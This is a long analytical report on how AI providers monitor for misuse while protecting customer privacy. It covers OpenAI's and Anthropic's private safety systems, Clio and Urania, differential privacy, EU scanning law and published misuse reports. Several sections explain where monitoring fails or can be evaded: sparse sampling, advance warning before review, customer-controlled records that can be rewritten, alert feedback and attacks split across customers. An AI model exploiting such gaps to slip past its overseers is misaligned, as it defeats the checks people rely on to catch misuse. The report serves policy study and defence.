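| Arrangement | What OpenAI stores for monitoring | Whether its staff may read it |
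|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | No content; the customer stores it | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Content in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

OpenAI used to call Private Retention "Eyes Off". After notifying specific customers in writing, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for them and to store their content on its own infrastructure. This makes the August promise less firm than it sounded, because a hospital could keep its zero data retention agreement and still have its content stored when it uses the newest model.

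In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to content on its servers. The documentation's short description of Private Retention covers encryption and the ban on human review, but not who holds the keys, and refers customers to Appendix A of the white paper for more. OpenAI's employees can't open the logs on their own if the customer holds the keys, but if OpenAI holds them, the customer depends on employees following a rule.

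It is also unclear how much OpenAI stores. The description of Private Retention suggests that OpenAI keeps all of the customer's content. But a note on the Decisions API, one of the interfaces that connect customers' software to the models, says that "flagged content and a sample of requests may be retained" for automated safety review. The note says the same policy applies to the more widely used Responses API.

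Keeping only part of the traffic would make linking much weaker. The attacker in the earlier example sent 13 revealing requests, none of which looked bad alone. If the classifiers flagged none of them and OpenAI kept a random 1% of the rest, the chance that it kept two or more is

1 − 0.99^13 − 13 × 0.01 × 0.99^12 ≈ 0.7%

so software would almost never have two of them to compare. The sample is better suited to a random audit, in which software looks for misuse that the classifiers missed and no person reads the conversations.

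Under Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read the conversations that matter most, those the classifiers flag, while the rest of the customer's traffic keeps its earlier protection. OpenAI can impose it on a customer when this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". This is a sensible fallback, but OpenAI promises to notify the customer in advance, so a customer planning an attack would learn that OpenAI had become suspicious before its staff could read any of the flagged conversations.

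Both Private Retention and Safety Retention cover only three of OpenAI's interfaces. Live voice and image generation are among those left out.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, had written in August that the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution", according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. The public beta began in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

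In Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer keeps its prompts and responses in its own account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. It can use its own encryption keys, decide who has access and log each access itself. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the most recent traffic. Anthropic says they look for, among other things, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen access keys.

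When the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its own storage or feed into its existing software for tracking security alerts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the content, and Anthropic doesn't use it to train models or classifiers. For some customers of Amazon and Google, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself and the data never leaves its systems.

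In its September announcement, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer that wanted all of the protection had to choose each one. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing the data and moving it in and out.

The temporary zero data retention for eligible customers now also covers Fable 5.2, but Anthropic limits it to customers' own internal business applications and can withdraw it, for example in response to misuse. According to its guide to zero data retention agreements, Anthropic has also long kept the classifiers' results for customers with these agreements, so a record that a customer's content looked suspicious may remain after the content itself is deleted.

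| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where content sits | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The customer, under the August plan | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What reads the content | Automated systems | Automated systems, sometimes run by the cloud company |
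| What the customer receives | A full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the provider's staff receive | A category and a severity | Not described in the announcement |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |

The largest difference may be who receives an alert. OpenAI describes a signal that goes back to the company, which can use it to restrict an account. Anthropic describes flags that "go directly to the customer", whose staff then handle them. If that is the whole arrangement, Anthropic has chosen to rely on its customers to stop misuse, although its ordinary real-time checks can still block individual requests.

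### Suspected child abuse images

OpenAI makes one exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse. It scans images and files when customers submit them. If a classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, whether the customer has zero data retention or Private Retention. OpenAI notes that the law requires it to report such material. (American law requires a provider to report apparent abuse images that it knows about, but doesn't oblige it to search for them.)

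Cases involving abuse images would be hard to leave to the customer. An employer can keep suspicious requests about software flaws and study them for a week, but it could break the law by keeping or sharing an abuse image. The image is also strong evidence without the context needed to judge a request about remote access.

Some innocent people will still lose their privacy. If a hospital uploads a dermatologist's photograph of a child's rash and the classifier wrongly flags it, someone at OpenAI will see the child's body. Matching files against the fingerprints of known images would rarely make this error, but it can't detect new images. The exception covers images but not written conversations, so OpenAI's staff would not see a written plan to abuse a child.

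### Summaries of many conversations

If a provider only wants to know what kinds of misuse exist, it can hide individual conversations from its staff and let them read descriptions of large groups of conversations. Anthropic described the best-known system for this, Clio, in December 2024.

Claude first writes a short summary of each conversation, and is instructed to leave out names and other personal details. An embedding model and a standard method called *k*-means then group summaries with similar meanings. Claude gives each group a title and description, and sorts the groups into broader themes. An analyst might see that several thousand people asked for help with job applications, without seeing any of the applications.

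A description of three people's conversations could identify one of them, so Clio discards any group below a minimum number of accounts or conversations. Finally, Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private details.

Alex Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, tested it on 19,476 synthetic conversations in several languages. They had generated the conversations themselves, so they knew the true topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for mapping common uses, but it gives little information about rare misuse. Synthetic conversations are also probably tidier than real ones.

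Clio found some abuse in real traffic. One group was a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

It also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They missed some sexual content when users asked Claude to translate it, and they wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Reviewing a random sample can reveal the same kinds of error, but people have to read the conversations.

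Anthropic didn't let Clio's findings trigger enforcement automatically. To ban a spam network, a provider has to trace it back to specific accounts, which then lose their privacy protection. Summaries are therefore much more useful for learning what kinds of misuse to look for than for identifying who is responsible.

### Differential privacy

A minimum group size is a rough form of protection. Suppose a system describes only groups of at least 20 accounts, and a spy wants to know whether a politician has asked about a particular illness. The spy opens 19 accounts and asks about the illness from each. If a description of the group appears, someone else must have asked too, and the spy may have good reason to think it was the politician. Clio's final check might not catch this, because the description contains nothing private.

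Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, protects against such tricks by adding random noise to the results. The noise is meant to make any published result almost as likely as it would be if one person's data were completely different. An observer then learns almost nothing about that person from the result, whatever else the observer knows or controls.

In symbols, let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that differ in one person's conversations, and let *M* be the process that produces the published result. For every set of possible results *S*, the process must satisfy

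Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*]

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0, the result can't depend on any one person's data. At ε = 1, any result is at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely with one person's real data as with any other data in its place. Many systems also allow a tiny probability, δ (delta), that this limit fails.

In 2025, Daogao Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania, which uses differential privacy to produce summaries like Clio's. It first groups conversations with a clustering method that adds noise. It then takes a few keywords from each conversation, counts them within each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps only the common keywords. A language model writes each group's description from these keywords, without access to the conversations.

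The last step preserves differential privacy because, if the keywords satisfy the guarantee, so does anything a model writes from them alone. Clio depends on Claude to follow its instructions to leave out personal details, whereas the model that writes Urania's descriptions sees only the keywords and so has no conversations to leak.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a version of Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. They also attacked both systems by trying to work out whether a particular conversation was in the data, and Urania resisted the attack better. But Urania provides less detail, since a handful of common keywords contains much less information than a set of full summaries.

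### Why the guarantee hides a lone offender

The same guarantee makes it impossible to reliably find one person who is planning something terrible. Suppose an alarm satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and is meant to go off when a single bomb-maker is among a provider's users. If it has a 1% chance of going off when there is no bomb-maker, it has at most a 2.7% chance when there is one.

A more sensitive alarm would also be useless, because it would raise too many false alarms. If it went off 90% of the time when the bomb-maker was present, it would be silent the other 10%. It could then be silent at most 27% of the time when the bomb-maker was absent, so it would raise a false alarm at least 73% of that time.

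Bayes' rule gives the same answer. At ε = 1, a published result can multiply the odds that a particular person is an offender by at most about 2.7. If one person in a million is an offender, raising those odds to even takes a factor of about a million. That would require an ε of about 13.8, at which the privacy guarantee would protect hardly anybody.

Better engineering can't fix this, because the guarantee covers everyone and the system can't exclude the guilty. But differential privacy hides large groups much less well. For example, a system might count the accounts that share a theme, add noise that 95% of the time falls between −3 and 3, and publish the theme only if the noisy count exceeds 21.

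| Accounts that share the theme | Chance that the theme appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 5 | 1 in 18 million |
| 15 | 0.1% |
| 21 | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% |

(The noise here follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, the usual choice for counts.)

Monitoring with differential privacy would almost certainly detect a spam network of several hundred accounts, but it would miss the five-account fraud ring from the earlier example. It therefore suits misuse that a provider could also find with a modest random sample, and it spares people from having strangers read their conversations. It does not help with the rare, dangerous cases that worry providers most.

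What the guarantee covers also matters. One that hides any single conversation gives much weaker protection to a person who has had 50 of them, because the limits on what each conversation can reveal multiply together. That would make it easier to find the fraud ring, and also an innocent person who talks to a chatbot about the same illness every day.

### Acting on an alert that nobody can check

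To stop a lone offender, a provider needs an alert about a particular account, and both new systems produce such alerts. The provider then has to decide what to do without reading the evidence.

In the earlier example, two checks left about 1,081 flagged conversations a day, of which 81 were real misuse. If nobody at the provider can read these conversations and the provider bans every flagged account, it bans about 12 innocent customers for each offender.

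The provider can ask its customers instead. Suppose that in 71 of the 81 real cases, the offender is a thief with a stolen key or an employee acting against the company's wishes, and the customer investigates and confirms the misuse. In the other ten, the customer is the offender and calls the alert a false alarm. The provider now has 71 confirmed cases and 1,010 denials. About 1% of the denials are lies, but the provider can't tell which ones.

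Hidden monitoring therefore works best when the customer is a victim. The hospital whose key was stolen has a strong reason to act on an alert, and it can probably do so faster than OpenAI could. Hidden monitoring is least effective against a company set up to commit fraud. Careful vetting reduces that risk, since a large bank is unlikely to run a romance scam, but a provider that offered hidden monitoring to any business that asked would soon attract fraudulent ones.

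Alerts can even help a dishonest customer. An alert for each failed attempt would give the customer some of the same help that the people who attacked Brown and colleagues' system got from access to the monitor's scores. OpenAI could still restrict that customer's account based on the signal it receives. Under Safety Retention, it could also read the flagged conversations if it warned the customer first.

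An offender that controls the records can also delete or rewrite them before an appeal. A provider could guard against this by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but changes if anyone alters the text. Neither company's announcement describes such a check. Without one, OpenAI would have to trust that the conversations a customer submits are the ones that caused the alert.

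Campaigns that involve several customers are another weak point. If an attacker uses keys stolen from five companies, each company's records hold only part of the attack. Software would have to compare the customers' private content to piece the attack together, and it is unclear from the announcements whether that is allowed. Comparing only the signals would show that five companies had cyber alerts in the same week, which could easily be chance.

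The provider also loses a way to improve its classifiers. One of Anthropic's reasons for storing data in June was to reduce false positives, but it has now promised not to train them on content that customers hold. It can still test the classifiers on synthetic examples and consumer traffic. Neither is much like a bank's daily work, so banks may get more false alarms in return for their privacy.

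Customers have to investigate those false alarms themselves. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's system, that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. A large bank has a security team that works through the night, but a ten-person software company may have nobody who knows what to do with an alert.

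### What the software can still read

Monitoring can hide customers' text from the provider's employees, but the provider's software still has to read the text to judge it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. Even if the customer keeps the data on its own servers, the monitor has to decrypt it to check it, and the model that answers the request also has to process it in readable form.

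Engineers can make it difficult for anyone to misuse that access. In confidential computing, a processor encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so that even the machine's operators can't read it. A companion technique, remote attestation, shows the customer which program is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer's key server compares this fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved, and releases the decryption key only if the two match.

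In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that monitoring methods that hide content from the provider give stronger guarantees than a policy can, because outsiders can audit them. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

Updates make this difficult. Each new version of the monitor has a new fingerprint, and a provider that discovers a dangerous jailbreak will want to update the monitor the same day. If customers inspect every version before approving it, the monitor will often be out of date. If they approve updates automatically, the provider could send them a version that copies out the text, and the attestation would prove only that the customer was running that version.

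Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on this kind of infrastructure. But *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* warns that it doesn't give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the maker of the chip and the system that monitors for abuse, among others. The monitor is a particular concern because it is designed to examine private text and report on it to someone else.

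Gogia thought that OpenAI's design was entirely workable and that the hard part would be verifying it. Neither company had published an independent audit when their plans became public in August. An audit would be more useful to customers than another assurance that no employee can see their content, particularly if the auditors also examined which categories the software searches for and who can add new ones. The categories matter because a monitor that can recognise plans for a cyberattack could recognise plans for a labour strike just as easily, and its alerts would be equally short.

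## The case against scanning everyone's conversations

Many civil liberties groups, privacy scholars and data protection authorities object to the scan itself, even if the provider's employees can't see the text. They think a company should have some reason to suspect a person before it examines what that person wrote. They also argue that people hold back when they feel watched, and that a system built to find one kind of wrongdoing soon acquires other uses.

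### Suspicion before search

In December 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, compared chat logs to handwritten diaries. It gave examples of what people ask chatbots, such as how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. EFF argued that American police need a warrant to get these logs, which requires them to show a judge probable cause and describe exactly what they want to search.

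The warrant rule binds only the government, but critics think the reasoning behind it also applies to a private company that scans its own service. Police who searched every house in a city would find some stolen goods, but nearly all the houses would belong to honest people. In the earlier example of 100 violating conversations among 100 million, a provider that scores every conversation examines about a million innocent ones for each violating one.

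Researchers have raised the same objection in Europe to the scanning of private messages. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reports on an open letter that 594 researchers had signed by 1 December. They compare the scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and forwards the footage to the police.

Supporters of scanning reply that software exposes very little if it scores an innocent conversation and keeps no record of it. hi-tech.ua's *European Parliament blocks extension of private message scanning* reports that technology companies say hash matching is not reading messages in the usual sense. The living-room comparison is a poor fit for software that works this way, because most of the footage would never leave the room. It applies much better to the conversations that software flags and passes to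 a person.

Critics answer that users can't check whether the software keeps no record of what it scans, and that a provider can quickly add a category of content to flag or lower the threshold for flagging. In 2013, the legal scholar Neil Richards argued that surveillance also gives the watcher power over the watched, which can lead to blackmail, discrimination or selective enforcement. On this view, a provider that scans everyone gains power over its users even if it never opens a file.

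A conversation with an AI model differs from a letter to a friend because the model has to process the text to answer it. Critics of scanning can reply that people share information for a purpose. A patient tells a doctor about drug use to get treatment, and would feel betrayed if the doctor also assessed whether to call the police. This objection is a good reason to limit what a provider does with the results of a scan, but a weaker reason to oppose a check that only decides whether the model should answer.

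### Europe's dispute over private messages

EU law protects the confidentiality of electronic messages. Since 2021, a temporary exception has let email and messaging companies scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control", that would also have covered end-to-end encrypted messages.

The exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In March, members of the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 to extend it, but wanted scanning to be targeted and to exclude encrypted messages, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. A majority later voted down an extension, and the exception lapsed. In July, the EU restored it until April 2028, but it still excludes encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until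 2028* (2026).

Negotiators are still arguing about the permanent law and plan to meet again on 8 December. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, describes their positions as set out in a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require advance approval. The negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

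The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises EU institutions on privacy, takes a position between these two. In *Opinion 7/2026*, the EDPS accepts that fighting child abuse is a legitimate aim but objects that companies have very broad discretion over whether and how to monitor. The EDPS wants the law to limit scanning to a subset of communications and set the criteria for choosing that subset. In 2020, the EDPS called automated analysis of all text messages excessive, even if the software looked only for "relevant key indicators". Classifiers that score every AI conversation for signs of misuse do something very similar.

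The opinion also raises a legal problem that could affect AI providers. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a business generally can't justify processing personal data by claiming a "legitimate interest" in helping the police catch criminals. An AI provider presumably has a stronger claim when it scans to stop people from misusing its own product than when it scans mainly to find people to report.

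### What scanning messages has achieved

Misuse has victims too, and child-protection groups think people debating privacy often overlook them. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reviews how the temporary exception worked in 2023 and 2024. It found that authorities had identified thousands of children and companies had removed millions of images and videos from circulation. If a company stopped scanning, some of that abuse would continue unnoticed.

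But the report's data don't show how much of the benefit came from scanning. Some countries' figures for identified children include cases that victims or other people reported, and other countries sent no figures. The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning was proportionate, but also that there were "no indications" that it was disproportionate.

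Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the law, calls this an argument from ignorance. He points out in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission couldn't link companies' reports to convictions, and argues that legislators who restrict a fundamental right must prove that the restriction works. He is right about the burden of proof. But missing conviction data don't show that scanning fails, since a report can lead the police to a child without leading to a conviction.

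The two sides also disagree about how many mistakes detectors would make. TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors* describes an earlier letter in which over 500 researchers warned that detectors would make an unacceptable number of mistakes among hundreds of millions of users. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* answered a similar warning by saying that critics had made the same prediction about image matching, and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

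Both can be right, because they refer to different tools. The Commission reports a false positive rate as low as one in 50 billion for some tools. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items in 2023, so at that rate it would wrongly flag about one item every four years. Finding grooming and new abuse material takes more judgment. Yubo, a social app, uses software for this, and its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases flagged as grooming in 2023 and 13% in 2024.

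Detecting most AI misuse is much more like detecting grooming than matching a known image, so we can infer little from the excellent record of image matching about how well scanning AI conversations would work.

### The parts of the privacy cost

The Commission's report is also useful because it requires companies to count some of the harm their scanning does to innocent people. The table separates that harm into parts, with an example of each from message scanning.

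| Part of the cost | What companies reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent items scored | Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse | How many came from the EU |
| Innocent items people read | Reviewers at Google rejected 18 of 1,576 automatic flags in 2023 | Flags from tools other than image matching |
| Time kept | Google, Meta and LinkedIn kept detected material for at most 12 months | How long false alarms stay on file |
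| People with access | No figure | The whole number |
| Wrong enforcement | Meta reversed its action on about 11,600 items in 2023, after appeals over 254,500 | Mistakes that nobody appealed |

Almost everything these companies scan is innocent. Over two years, LinkedIn processed about 49 million images and videos from the EU and found three abuse images. How serious the intrusion was depends almost entirely on what happened to the rest. If the software compared each file with a list of known abuse images and kept nothing, the loss of privacy per file was close to zero.

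Storing conversations can harm privacy more than reading them does. In the earlier example of two automated checks, people read about 1,000 innocent conversations a day. If the provider keeps these false alarms for two years, which is how long Anthropic can reportedly keep flagged content, it stores about 730,000 at any time. If it also keeps those its second check cleared, the total is about 73 million.

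AI companies could publish all of these numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic already report some of them, such as appeals against bans, but neither regularly publishes how many conversations people read or how many people can open them.

Other harms are hard to quantify. A request for a soup recipe and an account of a rape each count as one reviewed conversation, though reading the second is more invasive. A wrongful ban may waste one person's afternoon and destroy another's business, while a wrongful report can bring the police to someone's door. The questions that people were afraid to ask are even harder to count.

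### How stored conversations reach other people

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in The New York Times' copyright case. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but until late September it had to keep them.

That order only stopped OpenAI from deleting chats. In December 2025, a court ordered the company to give the opposing lawyers 20 million conversations. The legal study *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that within three months the demand had grown by another 108 million. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, but nearly all the conversations belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case.

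These orders are weaker evidence against misuse monitoring than they seem. The 20 million conversations dated from before the preservation order, and OpenAI had probably kept most of them so that users could return to their own chats. It would have kept them even without monitoring for misuse. The argument is much stronger against rules like Anthropic's 30-day requirement, which created a store of conversations for customers who would otherwise have had none.

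Christakis thinks a stored conversation can reach outsiders in four ways, through a provider's report to the police, a government demand, a data breach or a lawsuit. American courts treat a chat with an AI model as an ordinary record, without the protection the same words would have in a doctor's or lawyer's office. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) describes a federal judge's ruling that attorney-client privilege did not cover a man's conversations with Claude, even though he had used them to prepare for meetings with his lawyers.

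Police can also use reverse warrants, in which they name a search phrase and ask a company for everyone who typed it, rather than naming a suspect and asking for that person's records as in an ordinary warrant. EFF wants AI companies to commit to fighting such orders in court, telling users about demands before complying, and publishing how many they receive. Misuse monitoring could make reverse searches easier, because a provider that has kept its classifiers' results already has a list of everyone whose questions they flagged as possibly about bomb-making.

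### Project Lily

A provider can remove names before people read a conversation, as it might for a random audit. The best recent evidence on how well that works comes from Project Lily, an OpenAI programme intended to improve the model's answers rather than catch misuse.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents and real prompts, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies. The ratings were meant partly to make the model flatter its users less and stop presenting itself as human. The contractors could see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI tried to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through, and Cox found such details in some of the prompts. A person who worked with the prompts doubted that users imagined a contractor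 reading them.

The leaks don't show how often the filter failed. But any filter that looks for names and addresses will struggle to anonymise a life story. If a woman writes that she is the only vet on a small island and suspects her husband, the harbourmaster, of hiding debts, her neighbours could identify her without a name. Removing the details that identify her would also remove much of what a reviewer needs to understand the conversation.

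Reviewers who look for misuse may see more than the Lily contractors did, because banning a user requires account details. But Cox reports that Anthropic also uses human review to improve its models, so people would still read some users' conversations if providers stopped scanning for misuse.

### Whether people hold back

EFF wrote that without privacy protections, people "would be chilled" in using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. It cited no study, and there is very little direct evidence on whether this happens with chatbots.

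The best evidence that monitoring deters legal use comes from services other than AI. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the American government monitored the internet. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all legal to read, fell by about 20% after the revelations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also became less likely to search Google for terms they thought could get them into trouble with the government.

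These studies show that fear of surveillance can deter people from lawful reading, but a provider's classifiers may have a smaller effect. Snowden's revelations were front-page news for months and concerned a government that can imprison people. Users have less to fear from a company that can close their accounts, unless they expect it to report them to the police.

Surveys of chatbot users measure worry more than behaviour. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Canadians felt "extreme concern" about their privacy when using AI tools, the highest share for any situation in the survey. Some of them may still have shared private information with these tools.

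Many people confide in chatbots. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) describes users who share what they would never tell another person. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be about 1.8 million people at its current number of users.

EFF could still be right, because people don't hold back in response to monitoring they don't know about. Canadian regulators found that many ChatGPT users hadn't understood that their conversations helped train the model, according to LiveWire Calgary's *Privacy commissioners’ report on OpenAI emphasizes Calgarians’ need for better online safety* (2026). If users are equally unaware of misuse monitoring, their openness now is a poor guide to how they would behave if they understood it.

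A provider could test whether monitoring causes self-censorship by showing a prominent notice about it to a random half of its users, then comparing how often each half asked about illness, debt or abuse at home. Until someone publishes such a trial, self-censorship with chatbots is a plausible harm of unknown size. It could be serious even if it is uncommon, because a woman who decides not to ask how to leave a violent husband may have nobody else to ask.

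### New uses for the same system

The researchers who opposed the European law in 2025 warned of "function creep", in which a system built for one purpose gradually gets others. The European exception has outlasted its original deadline of August 2024. Legislators wrote it in 2021, extended it to April 2026, and later renewed it until 2028. According to the EDPS, the governments' negotiating position would make it permanent without substantially strengthening its safeguards.

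But the scanning hasn't spread as far as its supporters wanted. The 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages, and four years of opposition have kept them out. The European case is therefore good evidence that temporary scanning tends to last, but it only weakly supports the claim that its scope always grows.

AI conversations are being scanned for more purposes. Several American states now require chatbot companies to detect users who express suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* notes that none of these laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that the Canadian government threatened a new law after OpenAI did not alert the police about a user who later committed a mass shooting.

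Each of these uses has a strong reason behind it, and many people would be glad of software that noticed a suicidal teenager. Critics worry that the uses will accumulate, because once software scores every conversation, a new category is easy to add, and anyone who opposes it has to argue against help for a particular group of victims. A user who accepted scanning for weapons plots may not have agreed to let a company assess their mental health.

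### Regulating AI companies like banks

If scanning is going to happen anyway, the law could limit it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, by de Mello Barreto (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that carefully regulated monitoring could protect users better than the current arrangement, in which each company decides what to look for and when to tell the authorities.

A company can ban someone who attempts the most dangerous misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, but that person can move to another company's model. De Mello Barreto therefore wants a central system for reporting such attempts.

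One model is the American rule on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Courts have upheld the rule because, as one appeals court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Its weakness is that a company can avoid the duty to report by not looking, or by adopting encryption that prevents it from looking.

Lawmakers could go further and copy the rules for banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to record customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. Later rules also required them to report suspicious activity. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because it covered specific categories of transaction and the government still needed legal process to obtain banks' records.

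de Mello Barreto acknowledges that an AI conversation can reveal far more than a bank transfer. In 2018, the Supreme Court gave extra protection to the location records of mobile phones because they reveal so much about a person's life. If courts treat AI conversations similarly, blanket monitoring may be unconstitutional. The proposal therefore includes these safeguards:

- Software would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse.
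- Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk.
- Companies would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
- The police could not use the data to pursue lesser offences.
- An independent board would watch for new uses, and users could sue over improper access.

These safeguards would address much of the worry about function creep, since a company couldn't add a category whenever it liked. They wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to scanning people who aren't suspected of anything, because software would still examine every conversation.

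Bank reporting should also make supporters of scanning cautious. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury bureau that collects them. Firms have good reason to report too much if they could face a penalty for missing a crime but not for filing an unnecessary report. The law also forbids banks to tell customers that they have been reported, so an innocent customer can't correct a mistake. If lawmakers copied that rule for AI, users could not challenge reports to the government through the kind of appeals that now correct thousands of bans.

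A narrow threshold for reporting would help, but it is difficult to write. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor who supports bringing AI platforms under online safety law, told The Logic that the government would have to define the threshold "very narrowly".

### Checking people instead of conversations

Critics of universal scanning still need some way to stop dangerous misuse. The 594 researchers support the European Parliament's view that companies should analyse only the messages of suspects identified by a judicial authority. That would work for someone the police are already investigating, but an AI provider is often the first to have any evidence against a misuser, and it would lose that evidence if it had to wait for a judge to name a suspect.

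A provider can also restrict the dangerous capability. It can offer the public a model that can't or won't help with advanced hacking or virus design, and give a more capable one to people who prove who they are and why they need it. OpenAI's vetted access for security researchers is one example, and Greenblatt's separate biology model would be another. In the earlier example, 10,000 of 100 million accounts belonged to security professionals. If they all applied, the provider would check the backgrounds of one user in 10,000 instead of searching everyone's conversations for cyberattacks.

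Some controls can also be applied outside the AI model. A person who gets instructions for making a virus may still have to order DNA from a manufacturer. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a June appeal from life scientists, security experts and former White House officials for mandatory screening of such orders. This screening would catch a customer who got the instructions from an open model that nobody monitors, and it would involve far fewer people than scanning every chat.

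Vetting intrudes on privacy too. Applicants may have to hand over identity documents, an employer's name and an account of their research. The provider then holds a list of people with dangerous skills, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. Vetting also ends anonymity for anyone who needs the stronger model. Consumer Choice Center's *The CHAT Act*, an advocacy group's attack on age checks for chatbots, argues that losing anonymity discourages people from speaking freely, and points out that many British users got round similar checks with software that disguises their location. An honest student or independent researcher may also have no institution to vouch for them.

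Vetting also doesn't remove the need to check conversations. Someone could steal a vetted researcher's password, or the researcher could turn to crime. The public model also has to recognise a dangerous request before it can refuse it, unless the provider has removed the dangerous knowledge from the model. But the model can refuse without creating a record or involving a person, which avoids most of what critics dislike about scanning.

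Fraud is the larger gap. A romance scammer needs a model that writes warm, fluent letters, and a provider can't restrict that ability to vetted users. A provider that gives up scanning has to rely mostly on reports from victims, banks and the police to catch misuse of ordinary abilities, and those reports usually arrive after someone has lost money.

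## What published misuse reports show about detection

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on misuse they have stopped. These reports are the best public evidence on which kinds of monitoring find offenders, but the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

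### How providers first noticed each case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company learns of misuse: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The September report covers more than 30 cases, excluding rival companies' attempts to copy Claude. For 14 of them, Anthropic gives some indication of how it found the activity. Two began with outside tips, one with a request that a classifier blocked, and two with "internal detections". Anthropic attributes the other nine to its own investigations. That isn't very informative, since an investigator may have started from a classifier's flag, a search of stored logs or a newspaper article.

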